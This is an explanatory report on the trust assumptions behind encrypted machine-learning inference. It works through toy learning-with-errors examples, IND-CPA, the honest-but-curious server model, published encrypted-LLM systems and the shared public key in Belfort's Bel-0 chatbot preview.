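# Trust assumptions in encrypted cloud machine learning: who holds the keys, what the server is given, and whether it follows the protocol

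## How encrypted inference works and what it asks the user to trust

Encrypted inference means running a machine-learning model on data that stay encrypted the whole time. A hospital could send an encrypted scan to a company that hosts a diagnostic model, and the company could compute a diagnosis without being able to read it or the scan. The technique relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data and produces a result that only the holder of the decryption key can read. Researchers proposed the idea in 1978, and Craig Gentry published the first scheme for arbitrary computations in 2009.

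*Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) compares homomorphic encryption with other ways to keep a query to a large language model private from the company that answers it. Users can run the model on their own machines, if they can get the weights and have the hardware. They can send the query to a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, if they trust the enclave's hardware. Several parties can also compute the answer jointly, but this requires heavy communication between them. Homomorphic encryption, in the tutorial's words, works "without requiring trust in the server", but it requires so much computation that Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi consider existing systems for language models far from practical deployment.

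If a server holds only ciphertexts (encrypted data), the user does not have to trust it to keep the data secret. But the user still relies on some things outside the encryption. Following the exchange between user and server helps show what they are.

### The exchange

There are two parties. The client owns the input, encrypts it and decrypts the answer; the server runs the model. The client has a secret key, which decrypts, and an evaluation key, which the server needs in order to compute on ciphertexts but which does not decrypt them. Many systems add a public key, with which anyone can encrypt. Zama's *Inference in the cloud*, the documentation of a library for encrypted machine learning, gives the order of events:

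1. The developer compiles the model into a form that runs on ciphertexts and puts it on the server, along with a set of cryptographic parameters.
2. The client fetches those parameters and generates the secret key and the evaluation key.
3. The client sends the evaluation key to the server, then the encrypted input.
4. The server uses the evaluation key to run the model and sends back an encrypted result.
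5. The client decrypts the result, and can send further queries under the same keys.

With a language model, the client usually does a little of the work before step 3 by splitting the text into tokens and looking up the vector of numbers that stands for each one. It then encrypts the vectors. In the scheme that most such systems use, the server can only add, multiply, and shift the positions of numbers inside a ciphertext. Anything else in the model, such as the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities, needs a polynomial approximation built from additions and multiplications.

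The strength of the keys in step 2 depends on the parameters, which come from the server, the party the client wants protection from. A client that accepts them unchecked is trusting the server to have picked strong ones. The client can instead check them against the tables of safe values that cryptographers publish.

### A small example

*The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Ko, 2025) describes the basic method, known as learning with errors. In a small example, all arithmetic is modulo 101, so each step keeps only the remainder after division by 101. The secret key is 7. The possible messages are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the client multiplies each by 25 before encrypting it, so that neighbouring messages are 25 apart.

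To encrypt a message m, the client picks a random number a and a small random error e, and computes

b = a × 7 + 25 × m + e (modulo 101).

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). For message 1, with a = 12 and error 1, the sum is 84 + 25 + 1 = 110, which leaves b = 9. For message 2, with a = 30 and error −2, the sum is 210 + 50 − 2 = 258, which leaves b = 56. The server can add the two messages by adding the pairs, position by position.

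| | Message | a | Error | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ciphertext | 1 | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| Second ciphertext | 2 | 30 | −2 | 56 |
| Their sum | 3 | 42 | −1 | 65 |

The server receives only the columns a and b, and it does the addition without the client's secret key, 7. To decrypt (42, 65), the client subtracts 42 × 7 = 294 from 65 and gets −229, which is 74 modulo 101. The nearest multiple of 25 is 75, so the answer is 3.

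The client got 74 instead of 75 because the errors 1 and −2 add up to −1. These small random errors are the noise, and the security of the scheme depends on them. Without noise, the first ciphertext would be (12, 8), and anyone who knew that it held message 1 could subtract 25 and solve 12 × s = 84 to find the key. A longer key without noise would only mean more equations of the same kind, which school algebra can solve. Noise makes every equation slightly wrong, and no known algorithm can efficiently solve large systems of such equations.

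In the toy version, an attacker can try all 101 possible keys. Most real schemes replace the single numbers with long polynomials, and the problem of finding the secret is then called Ring-LWE. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, by Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, includes tables of sizes for these schemes. For a secret polynomial with 32,768 coefficients, each −1, 0 or 1, the tables limit the modulus to at most 868 bits if breaking the scheme is to be as hard as searching for a 128-bit key. The errors are tiny by comparison, with a standard deviation of about 3.2.

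Noise also limits the computation. Rounding gives the right message only while the size of the total error stays below half the spacing, here 12.5. Suppose the server adds six more ciphertexts to the sum, each an encryption of 0 with error −2. The total should still be 3, but the error has reached −13, so the client computes 62, rounds it to 50 and reads the answer as 2. Because 2 is also a valid message, the client can't tell from the result that it is wrong.

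Addition uses up this margin slowly, but multiplication uses it up much faster. When the server multiplies a ciphertext by a known number, such as a model weight, it multiplies the error by that number too. A deep neural network is a long chain of such steps.

### Exact schemes, CKKS and bootstrapping

The schemes in use fall into two families, depending on whether decryption removes the noise. The exact schemes, chiefly BFV, BGV and TFHE, remove it and return the exact result, as in the example. CKKS, which Lim and colleagues call the primary scheme in machine learning, handles real numbers approximately and leaves the noise in. A CKKS-style decryption of the sum above would return 74 ÷ 25, or 2.96. That is usually good enough for a neural network, whose calculation is approximate anyway, and CKKS compensates for the lost accuracy with speed by packing many numbers into one ciphertext and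 operating on all of them at once. Standards bodies also treat the two families separately. The second part of ISO's *Information security — Fully homomorphic encryption*, a draft standard, covers BGV and BFV under exact arithmetic, while DIN's *Information security* (2026) lists a third part for approximate numbers.

Before the noise in a ciphertext grows too large, the server can use an operation called bootstrapping to produce a new ciphertext of the same message with less noise. *Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping* (2026) explains that bootstrapping in TFHE can also apply a function to the message while reducing the noise. In CKKS, bootstrapping allows the ciphertext to undergo more multiplications, and it is often the slowest part of running an encrypted language model.

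### What "secure" means

When the designers of an encrypted service call its encryption secure, they nearly always mean that it has a property called IND-CPA, short for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. *Homomorphic Encryption Standard* (Albrecht, Chase and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of an industry and academic workshop, describes this property as a guessing game. The attacker has the evaluation key, and the public key if there is one, and can obtain encryptions of any messages it chooses. It names two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and must guess which. The scheme has the property if no feasible attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

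This is why encryption has to be random. If message 1 always became (12, 9), the attacker could encrypt both candidates and compare.

The attacker in this game never sees anything decrypted. Cryptographers do have stronger notions, in which the attacker can also submit ciphertexts and get back the messages inside, but these fit homomorphic encryption badly. Under the strongest of them the attacker may submit anything except the challenge ciphertext itself. Bossuat and colleagues point out that no homomorphic scheme can survive this, and the toy numbers show why. Let the challenge be (30, 56). The attacker adds an encryption of 0, say (5, 36), and obtains (35, 92), which is a different ciphertext and so a permitted one, and which decrypts to the same message, 2. A weaker version, which allows decryptions only before the challenge arrives, is achievable in theory but impractical at present.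 So the field settled on IND-CPA. (A more recent notion, IND-CPA-D, adds decryptions of honestly produced ciphertexts.)

The other half of a security claim is an assumption about how the server behaves. IBM's *Security aspects*, part of the documentation for its HElayers library, gives the usual definitions. An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) server follows the protocol exactly but may record everything it sees and later try to extract information from it. A malicious server may depart from the protocol in any way. IBM also lists a covert adversary, which can cheat in the same ways but faces a penalty if the user catches it.

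According to IBM, state-of-the-art applications consider only honest-but-curious adversaries. *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption*, which accompanies OpenFHE, one of the main open-source libraries, says that the library's schemes are IND-CPA secure, so developers should use them under the honest-but-curious model, in which the adversary performs only valid operations and does not tamper with ciphertexts. This restriction is needed because a proof of IND-CPA security covers an attacker who studies ciphertexts for as long as it likes, but not one who makes up a ciphertext, gets the client to decrypt it and learns something from what the client does next.

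### The three assumptions

The claim that a cloud server can process a user's data without learning it depends on three assumptions: only the user holds the secret key, the evaluation key is safe to give to the server, and the server follows the protocol.

Anyone who learns the secret key, which is the number 7 in the example, can read every ciphertext that the client has produced or will produce under it, and no property of the scheme can prevent this. *EncFormer* (2026), a system for running transformer models on encrypted data, has the client generate all the keys, keep the secret one and send the rest, and calls this "the standard key-distribution pattern". Zama likewise tells developers that the client's key should never leave the client.

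IBM also describes other patterns for services with more than two parties. In one, many users share a secret key so that each can decrypt answers immediately, but IBM warns that "even one breach can invalidate the security of the entire system". In another, the model's owner holds the secret key and the users can only encrypt, so their privacy depends on the owner and the cloud company not working together. The mathematics is the same in each case, and a user told only that a service "uses homomorphic encryption" cannot tell which pattern applies.

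The client computes the evaluation key from the secret key and gives it to the server. The server needed no key for the addition above, but multiplication makes ciphertexts longer. Decryption computes b − a × s, and multiplying two such expressions produces a term in s². The product ciphertext therefore has three parts instead of two, and further multiplications add more. The server uses the evaluation key to bring it back to two parts. Albrecht and colleagues state that a party with only the public and evaluation keys learns nothing about the messages from the ciphertexts. *EI-DDLGN* (2026), a TFHE system for encrypted inference, likewise says that the keys on the server enable computation but not recovery of inputs or outputs. Zama even lets developers make the server's key public. The claim that this key is safe to share may well be correct, but it needs a separate argument because the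 key contains encrypted material about the secret key.

The user must also trust the server to run the agreed computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on ciphertexts without reading them, which also lets it alter them easily. For example, the server can add 25 to the second number of the first ciphertext, (12, 9). The client will then decrypt (12, 34) to 51, round to 50 and read 2 where the message was 1. A server could also run a smaller, cheaper model than the one the user paid for. *Cerium* (2025), which presents a framework for running large encrypted models on several graphics processors, states that encryption gives confidentiality but does not by itself guarantee the integrity of the computation, and it treats a server that returns incorrect results as out of scope. The first part of ISO's *Information security — Fully homomorphic encryption* also leaves out verification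 that the server computed the function correctly.

A dishonest server can threaten privacy as well as the accuracy of the answer, depending on what the client reveals afterwards. *Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Image Gradient Computation Based on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), which describes a CKKS system for image processing, argues that its scheme is safe under the semi-honest model because a chosen-ciphertext attack needs decrypted results and the user never sends any back. This security therefore depends on the client's behaviour as well as the cipher. A client that complains about a strange answer, or simply repeats the query, may give the server information about the decrypted result.

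The three assumptions need different kinds of evidence. An auditor can look for the secret key in the client's software and the company's service setup. Cryptographers have to assess whether the evaluation key is safe to give the server. An ordinary client can't tell whether the server ran the right program, because the client can inspect only a ciphertext, which looks the same either way.

Even if all three assumptions hold, the server still learns some things. *Cerium*'s threat model does not cover what the pattern of the computation reveals, including the size of the input, the number of tokens the model generates and which model the user queried.

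### Two senses of "deterministic"

The server in an encrypted service is sometimes described as behaving deterministically. This can mean that it runs only the agreed program, as an honest-but-curious server does, or that it returns the same ciphertext, bit for bit, whenever the program, inputs and keys are the same. Only the second property is properly called deterministic evaluation.

A server can follow the protocol without always returning the same output, and vice versa. Suppose two servers receive the ciphertexts from the example and both add them as agreed. One returns (42, 65). The other also adds a fresh encryption of 0, the pair (5, 36), and returns (47, 0). Both servers are honest and both results decrypt to 3, but the ciphertexts differ. Such variation is allowed, because Albrecht and colleagues define the server's operations as randomized algorithms. By contrast, a dishonest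 server that secretly runs a less demanding model may return the same wrong ciphertext every time.

"The same inputs" must also mean the same ciphertexts. Encryption is randomized, so a client that encrypts one message twice sends two different inputs and will get two different outputs, even from a deterministic server.

Repeatability matters in practice because it lets a system compare results from different machines. A thread on Zama's forum, *FHEVM deployment on the Sepolia Testnet*, describes a blockchain system in which several machines independently carry out the same encrypted computation. Honest machines produce identical ciphertexts, so the system accepts a result when enough of them agree. Randomized evaluation would break such a scheme. In *Reactive Correctness, sINDCPA-D-Security and Deterministic Evaluation for TFHE*, Smart and Walter (2025) report that randomized evaluation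 causes problems in real deployments, and they show how to remove the randomness from TFHE evaluation while still meeting a variant of IND-CPA-D. Matching ciphertexts show that the machines agree, but this is evidence that they ran the right program only if enough of them are honest.

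## The usual security argument, as made for an encrypted Llama 3

Most encrypted machine-learning systems do not check the server, whether by comparing results between machines or otherwise. Their designers assume that the server follows the protocol and argue that, if it does, it learns nothing. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with Themis, which runs Meta's language model Llama 3 8B under CKKS. Themis runs an encrypted 128-token prompt through all 32 layers of the model in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

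### What Themis assumes

Themis follows the usual exchange, in which the client holds the prompt and the secret key, and the server holds the model's unencrypted weights. The client only prepares the encrypted input and decrypts the result.

The server is honest but curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but may try to work out the prompt from the input ciphertexts, the evaluation keys, every intermediate ciphertext and anything public. Fan and colleagues treat the model's architecture and weights, the prompt's length, the cryptographic parameters and the running time as public. The goal is to keep the prompt and everything the server computes from it private, which depends on Ring-LWE being hard to solve.

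The threat model leaves out malicious servers, side-channel attacks, leaks through memory-access patterns, denial of service and protection of the weights. Some of these exclusions matter little to the user. No encryption scheme can stop a server from refusing to answer. Side channels are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing or power use. On the server they would expose little, because the server handles only ciphertexts and already has access to more of them than an eavesdropper could get. Themis also uses sample text to fix the number of softmax rounds in each layer beforehand, so that number does not vary with the user's prompt. A side channel on the client would be far more serious, because the client handles the secret key and the readable prompt.

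Leaving the weights unprotected is reasonable for Llama 3, whose weights are public. The design depends on the weights being public, because a client that looks up token vectors itself needs a copy of the embedding table, which is part of the model. *HE-LRM* (Mahajan, Garimella and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for encrypted recommendation models, treats such tables as the owner's intellectual property and criticises earlier designs that reveal them to the client.

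### Why the server's view gives nothing away

In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) set out the security argument more fully for AR-HE, a CKKS system that generates text with GPT-2. They list what the server has to work with, which cryptographers call the server's view: the encrypted prompt, the keys and parameters sent with it, and the ciphertexts the server computes. They claim that no feasible computation can distinguish this view from one in which the client encrypted only zeros.

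The argument has three steps:

1. The intermediate ciphertexts add nothing. The server makes them from the weights, the evaluation keys and the input ciphertexts, so anyone with those could make them too.
2. Replace the first input ciphertext with an encryption of zero. If the server could notice, an attacker could use the server's method to win the IND-CPA game. The attacker would name the real message and zero as its two candidates, apply the method to the ciphertext it received, and learn which one was inside.
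3. Replace the other input ciphertexts in the same way, one at a time. With k ciphertexts, the server's advantage in noticing the whole change is at most k times its best advantage for a single swap, which is still negligible.

The final view contains nothing about the prompt beyond public facts such as its length, so anyone who knows those facts could produce it. So whatever the server can work out from the real view, it could have worked out without receiving the prompt. The same reasoning applies to exact schemes, and *EI-DDLGN* relies on it for TFHE.

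The argument puts a limit on what the server can feasibly compute. This is a weaker guarantee than ciphertexts that contain no information about the prompt. In the earlier toy example, the ciphertext (12, 9) encrypted message 1 under the key 7. It is also a valid encryption of 0 under the key 68 with error 1, since 12 × 68 + 1 = 817, which leaves 9 modulo 101. This ciphertext alone therefore does not determine the message. But the client used the same key for the second ciphertext, (30, 56), which would need an error of at least 11 under the key 68, and the real errors were no larger than 2. With enough ciphertexts, only the true key gives small errors for all of them, so the prompt is safe only because that key is so hard to find.

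How hard it is to find the secret key depends on the parameters. Kanpak and Unat use polynomials with 65,536 coefficients and put their security at 128 bits. Themis, by Fan and colleagues, uses polynomials of the same size, with a chain of moduli whose product is roughly 2,200 bits long. For 128-bit security, the tables by Bossuat and colleagues give a limit of 868 bits on that product for polynomials half as long. The limit grows roughly in proportion to the length, which suggests a ceiling near 1,740 bits for the polynomials in Themis. By this rough estimate, Themis falls short of 128-bit security. An exact figure would require an estimate for its particular keys. A shortfall of this size would make the secret key easier to find than intended, but it would still be hard to find.

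### Where each assumption enters

Step 2 relies on the first assumption, that only the client holds the secret key, because the attacker in the IND-CPA game does not have that key. A server with a copy of the key could decrypt the first ciphertext and see whether it held zero, so the argument would fail. The client could not tell from the ciphertexts that this had happened.

Step 2 also needs the evaluation key to be safe to share, because the attacker in the game receives it. Kanpak and Unat note that this requires a further assumption, circular security, which is that publishing an encryption of the secret key under itself does no harm. They point out that every deployment that bootstraps makes this assumption. Themis bootstraps, so it needs circular security as well as the Ring-LWE assumption in its threat model. If circular security failed, even a server that followed the protocol might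 be able to read the prompt.

The argument also requires the client to send back nothing that depends on a decrypted result. Such a message would be part of the server's view, and nobody could fake it without knowing something about the prompt. Kanpak and Unat therefore state that the client returns no decryption result, which rules out a known key-recovery attack on approximate schemes. *Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Image Gradient Computation Based on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* extends the condition to tasks with several stages. If a later stage needs an earlier result, the server uses the encrypted version, so the user never has to upload a decrypted one.

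Text generation makes this condition harder to keep. Themis's 128-token test covers a single pass, which ends with a prediction of the next token. In the closest earlier systems, according to Kanpak and Unat, the client must decrypt the scores after every pass, choose a token, encrypt it and send it back. With GPT-2 small, this keeps the client online for 4.72 hours to produce 16 tokens. The client sends a fresh ciphertext each time, so the encryption still hides which token it chose. But if the client stops when the answer is complete, the server learns how long the answer was. AR-HE instead fixes the number of tokens in advance and chooses each one under encryption on the server, at 544 seconds per token, so the client can stay offline until the end.

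The argument depends less on the server's honesty than the threat models suggest. If the client sends its ciphertexts once and never reacts to the answer, the server receives the same messages whether or not it runs the right program. Step 1 would hold whatever the server computed, because the server would produce everything else itself from those messages. If it ran the wrong program, the prompt would stay secret, but the user would have no reason to believe the answer.

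If the client reacts to what it decrypts, privacy depends on the server being honest, because a dishonest server can choose what the client decrypts and watch the reaction. An honest server can therefore partly substitute for a silent client, and vice versa, but a client that shares decrypted CKKS results can expose its key even to an honest server.

Users may find it difficult to stay silent in practice. An honest server can return nonsense, because Themis's polynomial approximations of functions such as softmax are accurate only over a limited range of inputs. Fan and colleagues measured the ranges on sample text and widened them by a factor of 1.2, but they say the sample cannot guarantee that every prompt will stay within them. A user who gets a garbled answer may well resend the prompt without suspecting the server.

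### How other papers draw the boundary

*Cerium* says in its introduction that the confidentiality of homomorphic encryption requires no trust in hardware or software. Its threat model says only that no trust is necessary in "server-side hardware or software". This narrower claim is the accurate one, because the user has to trust the client software that holds the secret key. *Cerium* also sets aside model stealing, in which a client learns to imitate a model from its answers, because the client necessarily receives those answers.

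*FHEON* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2025), a framework for encrypted image classifiers, assumes that both parties follow the protocol but try to learn about each other's data. Its threat model excludes active attacks such as message tampering.

*EncFormer* and FESC need a different argument because their clients decrypt values partway through the computation. Both systems use homomorphic encryption for the linear parts of a model. For the rest, the client and server compute jointly on secret shares, which are random-looking numbers that add up to the real value. Before the client decrypts an intermediate value, the server adds a fresh random number to it. The decrypted number therefore reveals nothing about the real value, and the client uses it as its share.

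*EncFormer* proves that the whole sequence is secure by constructing a fake transcript for each part and swapping the fakes in one by one, much as in step 3 above. The proof covers a curious client as well as a curious server. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem, which states that the protocol reveals a public description of the computation, the message sizes, the timing and whether the protocol aborted. An abort reveals little when both parties are honest. But if the server could cause one by tampering with a ciphertext, the abort would be the kind of reaction that isn't allowed under the simpler argument.

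| System | Who may be curious | Model weights | Stated exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Njungle and colleagues | Client and server | Held unencrypted by the server | Active attacks, side channels, denial of service |
| *Cerium* | Client and server | Held unencrypted by the server; architecture public | Incorrect results, model stealing, metadata |
| *EncFormer* | Client and server | Hidden from the client; architecture public | Malicious parties, by assumption |
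| Zhu and colleagues | Client or server, without collusion | Hidden from the client; architecture public | Malicious behaviour, collusion, side channels |
| Fan and colleagues | Server | Public | Malicious server, side channels, access patterns, denial of service |

The papers differ most in how they treat the weights. The random masks in *EncFormer* and FESC protect them by limiting what the client sees. *Cachemir* (2026), which runs language models under CKKS, also aims to keep the prompt and the weights confidential, and says that its security reduces to that of CKKS. That works for the prompt, but IND-CPA security alone can't protect the weights, because it assumes an attacker without the secret key. The client, who would be the one trying to learn the weights, has that key.

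### A broader public claim

Descriptions for a wider audience tend to leave out the conditions. Kun, a Google engineer, works on HEIR, a compiler that converts trained models into programs that run on encrypted data. In a personal post from September 2026, Kun (2026) writes that unless someone has broken the cryptography, the computer running the program never gets "even a single bit of information" about the inputs, outputs or intermediate values. Google's announcement a month earlier, *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (2026), also by Kun, calls the guarantees "purely cryptographic".

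The claim is correct for a single query of fixed size if the client holds the key and does not react to the answer, even if the server does not follow the protocol. It is too broad as a description of a service in use, because cryptography does not determine who holds the key or what the client does after decrypting.

The personal post comes close to this problem later on, where Kun says that many people who want to use homomorphic encryption eventually realise that the server needs to learn one bit, such as whether a fingerprint matched. The client could decrypt the bit and send it back, but Kun objects that the client might lie. A zero-knowledge proof might remedy this by showing the server that the client decrypted correctly, without revealing the client's key. It would not restore the argument for the client's privacy, because the client would still be returning a decryption result. Kun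 concludes that near-term applications will have an easier time if the server does not need to see the output.

### The case for an honest-but-curious server

One reason for keeping to this threat model is that it is widely used. Njungle and colleagues say their assumptions are consistent with most earlier work, as do Mahajan and colleagues. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (Yang, Liu and Yao, 2026) also follows earlier systems, and *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which screens encrypted prompts for attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, describes a semi-honest server as the common choice.

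A shared threat model makes performance easier to compare. Fan and colleagues adapted THOR, an earlier method of arranging data in ciphertexts, to the model, hardware and cryptographic parameters used for Themis. THOR took 1,651.9 seconds, about four and a half times as long as Themis. If only one of the two had included a check on the server, it would be harder to tell how much of the gap came from the data layout. The agreement between papers shows only what researchers have settled on, not how cloud companies behave.

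Assuming that the server follows the protocol also makes security much easier to prove. For a purely homomorphic system, the proof needs little beyond IND-CPA, and even *EncFormer*'s proof for a hybrid system takes only a paragraph. If the server could send anything and watch the client's response, the proof would need one of the stronger security notions that fit homomorphic encryption badly.

Another argument for assuming that the server follows the protocol is that checking its work would take too much computation. In Kun's example of a small fraud detector, a three-layer network takes about 2 seconds on encrypted data and half a millisecond on ordinary data, a slowdown of 4,000 times. Repeating every computation on a second machine would double the work. Zero-knowledge proofs would add more, and Kun has heard that they are still hard to scale to schemes like CKKS. Researchers imply this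 argument more often than they state it. Njungle and colleagues cite practical performance, but as a reason for leaving the weights unencrypted.

The model fits some real dangers well, such as the data leaks, insiders and searches under a warrant that Kun mentions. In each case, someone obtains data that a company stored while running its service as promised, and finds only ciphertexts. The model fits a break-in less well, because an intruder who controls the server can also change the program it runs.

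## Who holds the secret key: the Bel-0 encrypted chatbot

The security argument for encrypted inference holds even if the attacker has everything except the secret key. On 30 November 2026 the Belgian company Belfort released Bel-0, an encrypted chatbot. Anyone can get the secret key for the public version. Belfort did this deliberately, disclosed it and plans to change it, but its launch announcement described a different arrangement.

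Bel-0 runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* that Bel-0 uses CKKS at a stated security level of 128 bits and that, as in AR-HE, the server chooses each new token under encryption. Belfort's chief executive, De Poorter (2026), writes in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Bel-0 produces about two tokens per second, after a wait of up to five seconds before the answer starts. *Current limitations*, a chapter of Belfort's white paper on Bel-0, gives a more exact speed of 1.7 tokens per second, so an answer of 100 tokens takes about a minute. Bel-0 accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens, the length for which Themis needed about six minutes per pass on one older GPU.

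### The launch statement and the preview

In the launch statement, De Poorter writes that the user's own device encrypts the data and that "only the user holds the key to read the answer". This means neither Belfort nor the cloud provider can see the data. De Poorter says that Belfort, unlike every other AI company, does not ask users to trust it with their data.

According to the limitations chapter, however, all users of the preview share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. A seed is the starting number for a program that produces random-looking output. The same program always turns the same seed into the same key, so publishing the seed amounts to publishing the key. Belfort warns that anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the preview can decrypt it, and says people should therefore use the preview only with test data.

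The 128-bit security level offers no protection here. It measures how hard it is to work out the secret key from the ciphertexts and evaluation keys, but anyone can derive the key from the public seed instead.

WIRED tried the chatbot and published a report on the day of the launch. According to 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026), a Belgian news article that summarises the report, WIRED found that the demo uses a single key stored on Belfort's own server, and advised readers not to trust it with secrets. In a real application, this would let the company decrypt its users' conversations. However, where Belfort stores the key matters little because the seed is public. Even if Belfort deleted the key from the server, anyone could regenerate it in moments, including Belfort.

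Unlike everyone else, Belfort receives the ciphertexts on its server. An outsider would first have to intercept them, which the ordinary encryption of a web connection is designed to prevent. Users of the preview therefore have about the same protection as users of any other chatbot, and they rely on the company not to read their messages.

The launch statement is thus right about the design of Bel-0 but wrong about the version that people can try. De Poorter tells readers to use only test data because Bel-0 is a research preview, but doesn't mention the shared key. On the chatbot's front page, Belfort tells visitors that "only you can read the answer" and invites them to ask "even what you'd never tell the cloud". Under the heading "Try a sensitive question", it offers sample questions in areas such as healthcare and finance. On the same page, it warns visitors, "Do not submit real sensitive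 data". A visitor who trusts the slogan over the warning could disclose a medical record to the company.

The Belgian newspaper De Tijd also made the simpler claim. According to 4Nieuws, it wrote that users of Belfort could be "certain" that nobody was reading along.

A shared key also makes the preview weaker evidence that the encrypted computation works. A server that has the secret key could decrypt the prompt, run Llama in the ordinary way, encrypt the answer and send it back. The user would receive a valid ciphertext either way. Nothing suggests that Belfort does this, but the user can't rule it out.

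A test with the user's own key would rule it out, provided the key stayed on the user's device. Without the key, the server could not read the prompt, so it could give a sensible answer only by computing on the ciphertexts. Belfort reports that testers have run Bel-0 end to end with their own secret and evaluation keys. Even such a test would not show which model produced the answer, and Belfort acknowledges that Bel-0 provides no proof of correct computation.

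### Why one key was cheaper than many

Belfort says all users share one secret key because the evaluation keys are so large. The server needs a separate set of evaluation keys for each secret key, and each set for Bel-0 takes up about 45 GB. Giving each of a thousand users their own secret key would require about 45 terabytes of storage.

Users would also have to upload those keys. Sending 45 GB takes an hour at 100 megabits per second and five hours at 20, which someone who wants to try a chatbot for five minutes will not accept. The user has to do this only once for each secret key. Each request to Bel-0 then adds about half a megabyte of traffic, almost all of it the encrypted prompt, so the initial upload is as large as 90,000 requests.

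Generating the keys also takes an hour, according to a WIRED figure reported by 4Nieuws. The secret key should take very little of that time, because it is only a list of small random numbers. Most of the hour presumably goes into the evaluation keys, which the client has to compute from the secret key. If the server computed them, it would need the secret key, and the user would lose the protection that separate keys were meant to provide.

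Belfort describes the shared key as "a choice for the preview and not a limit of the system", and the tests with individual keys support this. In future releases, each user or organisation is to have its own key, generated on its own device. Bel-0 now handles one request at a time and the cost per request is high, so Belfort also plans to serve several users at once in a production release in 2027. These two plans partly conflict. Ordinary language models become cheap when many users share the same GPUs and copy of the weights. Users with separate secret keys can share the weights, but each adds another 45 GB of evaluation keys that the server must store and use.

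An organisation could share one secret key among its staff. A hospital with a thousand employees could then upload one set of evaluation keys instead of a thousand. Belfort would be unable to read the hospital's prompts, but any employee with the key could read a colleague's prompts after obtaining the ciphertexts, and one stolen laptop could expose them all. IBM's warning about shared keys applies here on a smaller scale. A shared key is enough if the hospital only wants to protect its data from the cloud company. If staff in one department must not see another department's records, the hospital needs more keys.

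The provider handles the user's key even in some demonstrations that need little computation. Zama's *360 Privacy for Machine Learning* describes an online demo that classifies the sentiment of an encrypted message as positive or negative. The model is small, so generating the keys takes about 8 seconds and running the model about 12. Zama writes that the user's data are never at risk as long as the scheme is secure and the key stays on the user's device. In the online demo, however, the client and the server run on the same machine at Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models. That machine therefore generates the private key and handles the readable message as well as running the model.

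Zama discloses this and says the code would work equally well on two separate machines. Such a demo shows the speed and accuracy of the encrypted computation, but gives its users no privacy from whoever controls the machine. In one way it protects them less than Bel-0, which encrypts the prompt before it leaves the user's device.

### What the client has to get right

Moving the key to the user's device removes the provider's easiest way to read the data. The device must then generate, use and protect the key, and most of the resulting difficulties are unrelated to computing on encrypted data.

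The user has to trust the client software. As Belfort points out, this software sees the prompt before encryption and holds the key. It also sees the decrypted answer. If it sends any of these to someone else, the user has no privacy, even if the rest of the system works perfectly.

The client software usually comes from the company the user wants protection from. Bel-0's chat page runs JavaScript in the browser, and a website can deliver different code on each visit. If the company wanted to read one customer's prompts, or a court ordered it to, it could send that customer a modified page that also transmits the key, without having to break CKKS. Generating the key on the user's device would not prevent this, because the modified page would have access to it.

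A company can make such a change harder to hide by publishing the client's source code and letting outsiders confirm that the distributed program matches it. An installed program with signed updates also helps, because it gives auditors a fixed version to examine, unlike a page that the server sends afresh each time. A large customer could write its own client. These measures shift the user's trust to the people who inspect the code, but a small program for encryption and decryption is much easier to inspect than everything a cloud company does with its servers.

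The client also needs good random numbers, first to generate the secret key. A key with a nominal strength of 128 bits is no harder to guess than the seed used to generate it. If a faulty client used the current time in seconds as the seed, someone who knew the year the key was generated would have about 31.5 million seeds to try. That is equivalent to about 25 bits, and an ordinary computer could try them all quickly. In Bel-0 the seed is published, so there is only one to try.

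Each encryption also needs fresh randomness. In the toy scheme, the ciphertext for message 1 was (12, 9). Suppose a bug made the client use 12 again for message 2, with error −2. The sum is 84 + 50 − 2 = 132, so b = 31. The server can subtract 9 from 31 to get 22, which cancels the part that depends on the key because it is the same in both ciphertexts. Since 22 is close to 25, the spacing between messages, the server learns without the key that the second message is one higher than the first. The user would notice nothing, because both ciphertexts still decrypt correctly.

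The device then has to store the key for as long as the user wants to read anything encrypted under it, and malicious software could copy it during that time. Replacing the key regularly would limit the damage, but with Bel-0 each replacement requires another hour of key generation and another 45 GB upload. The size of the evaluation keys therefore gives users a reason to keep the same secret key for a long time, which makes a theft worse.

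Losing the key matters less for a chatbot than for stored data. A Bel-0 conversation is one prompt and one answer, and the server keeps no history between requests, so a user who loses the key can generate another and ask again. A hospital that keeps years of encrypted records in the cloud would lose them all if it lost the key and had no other copy of the records. It could leave a backup of the key with someone, but whoever has it can decrypt the records. If the provider keeps the backup so that it can restore lost keys, the provider can decrypt them too, which client custody was meant to prevent.

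Belfort points out that the server also sees the time of each request and the network address it came from, regardless of where the key is kept.

### Splitting the key

A user who does not want to hold the key alone, or to give it to the provider, can have it divided between several parties, an approach called threshold decryption. In *Introducing Zama Threshold Key Management System (TKMS)*, Cong, Dahl and colleagues describe a system in which each party receives a share of the decryption key, and the parties can use the key only if more than a set number of them cooperate. They never recombine the shares, even to decrypt.

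The toy scheme's secret key, 7, can be split among three parties using a straight line. The line starts at height 7 and rises by a random amount at each step, say 20. Its heights after one, two and three steps are 27, 47 and 67, and each party receives one of them. A single party learns nothing about the key, because a line through its point could start at any height. Any two parties could combine their points to find the line and trace it back to 7. This is Shamir's secret sharing, which Cong and colleagues build on.

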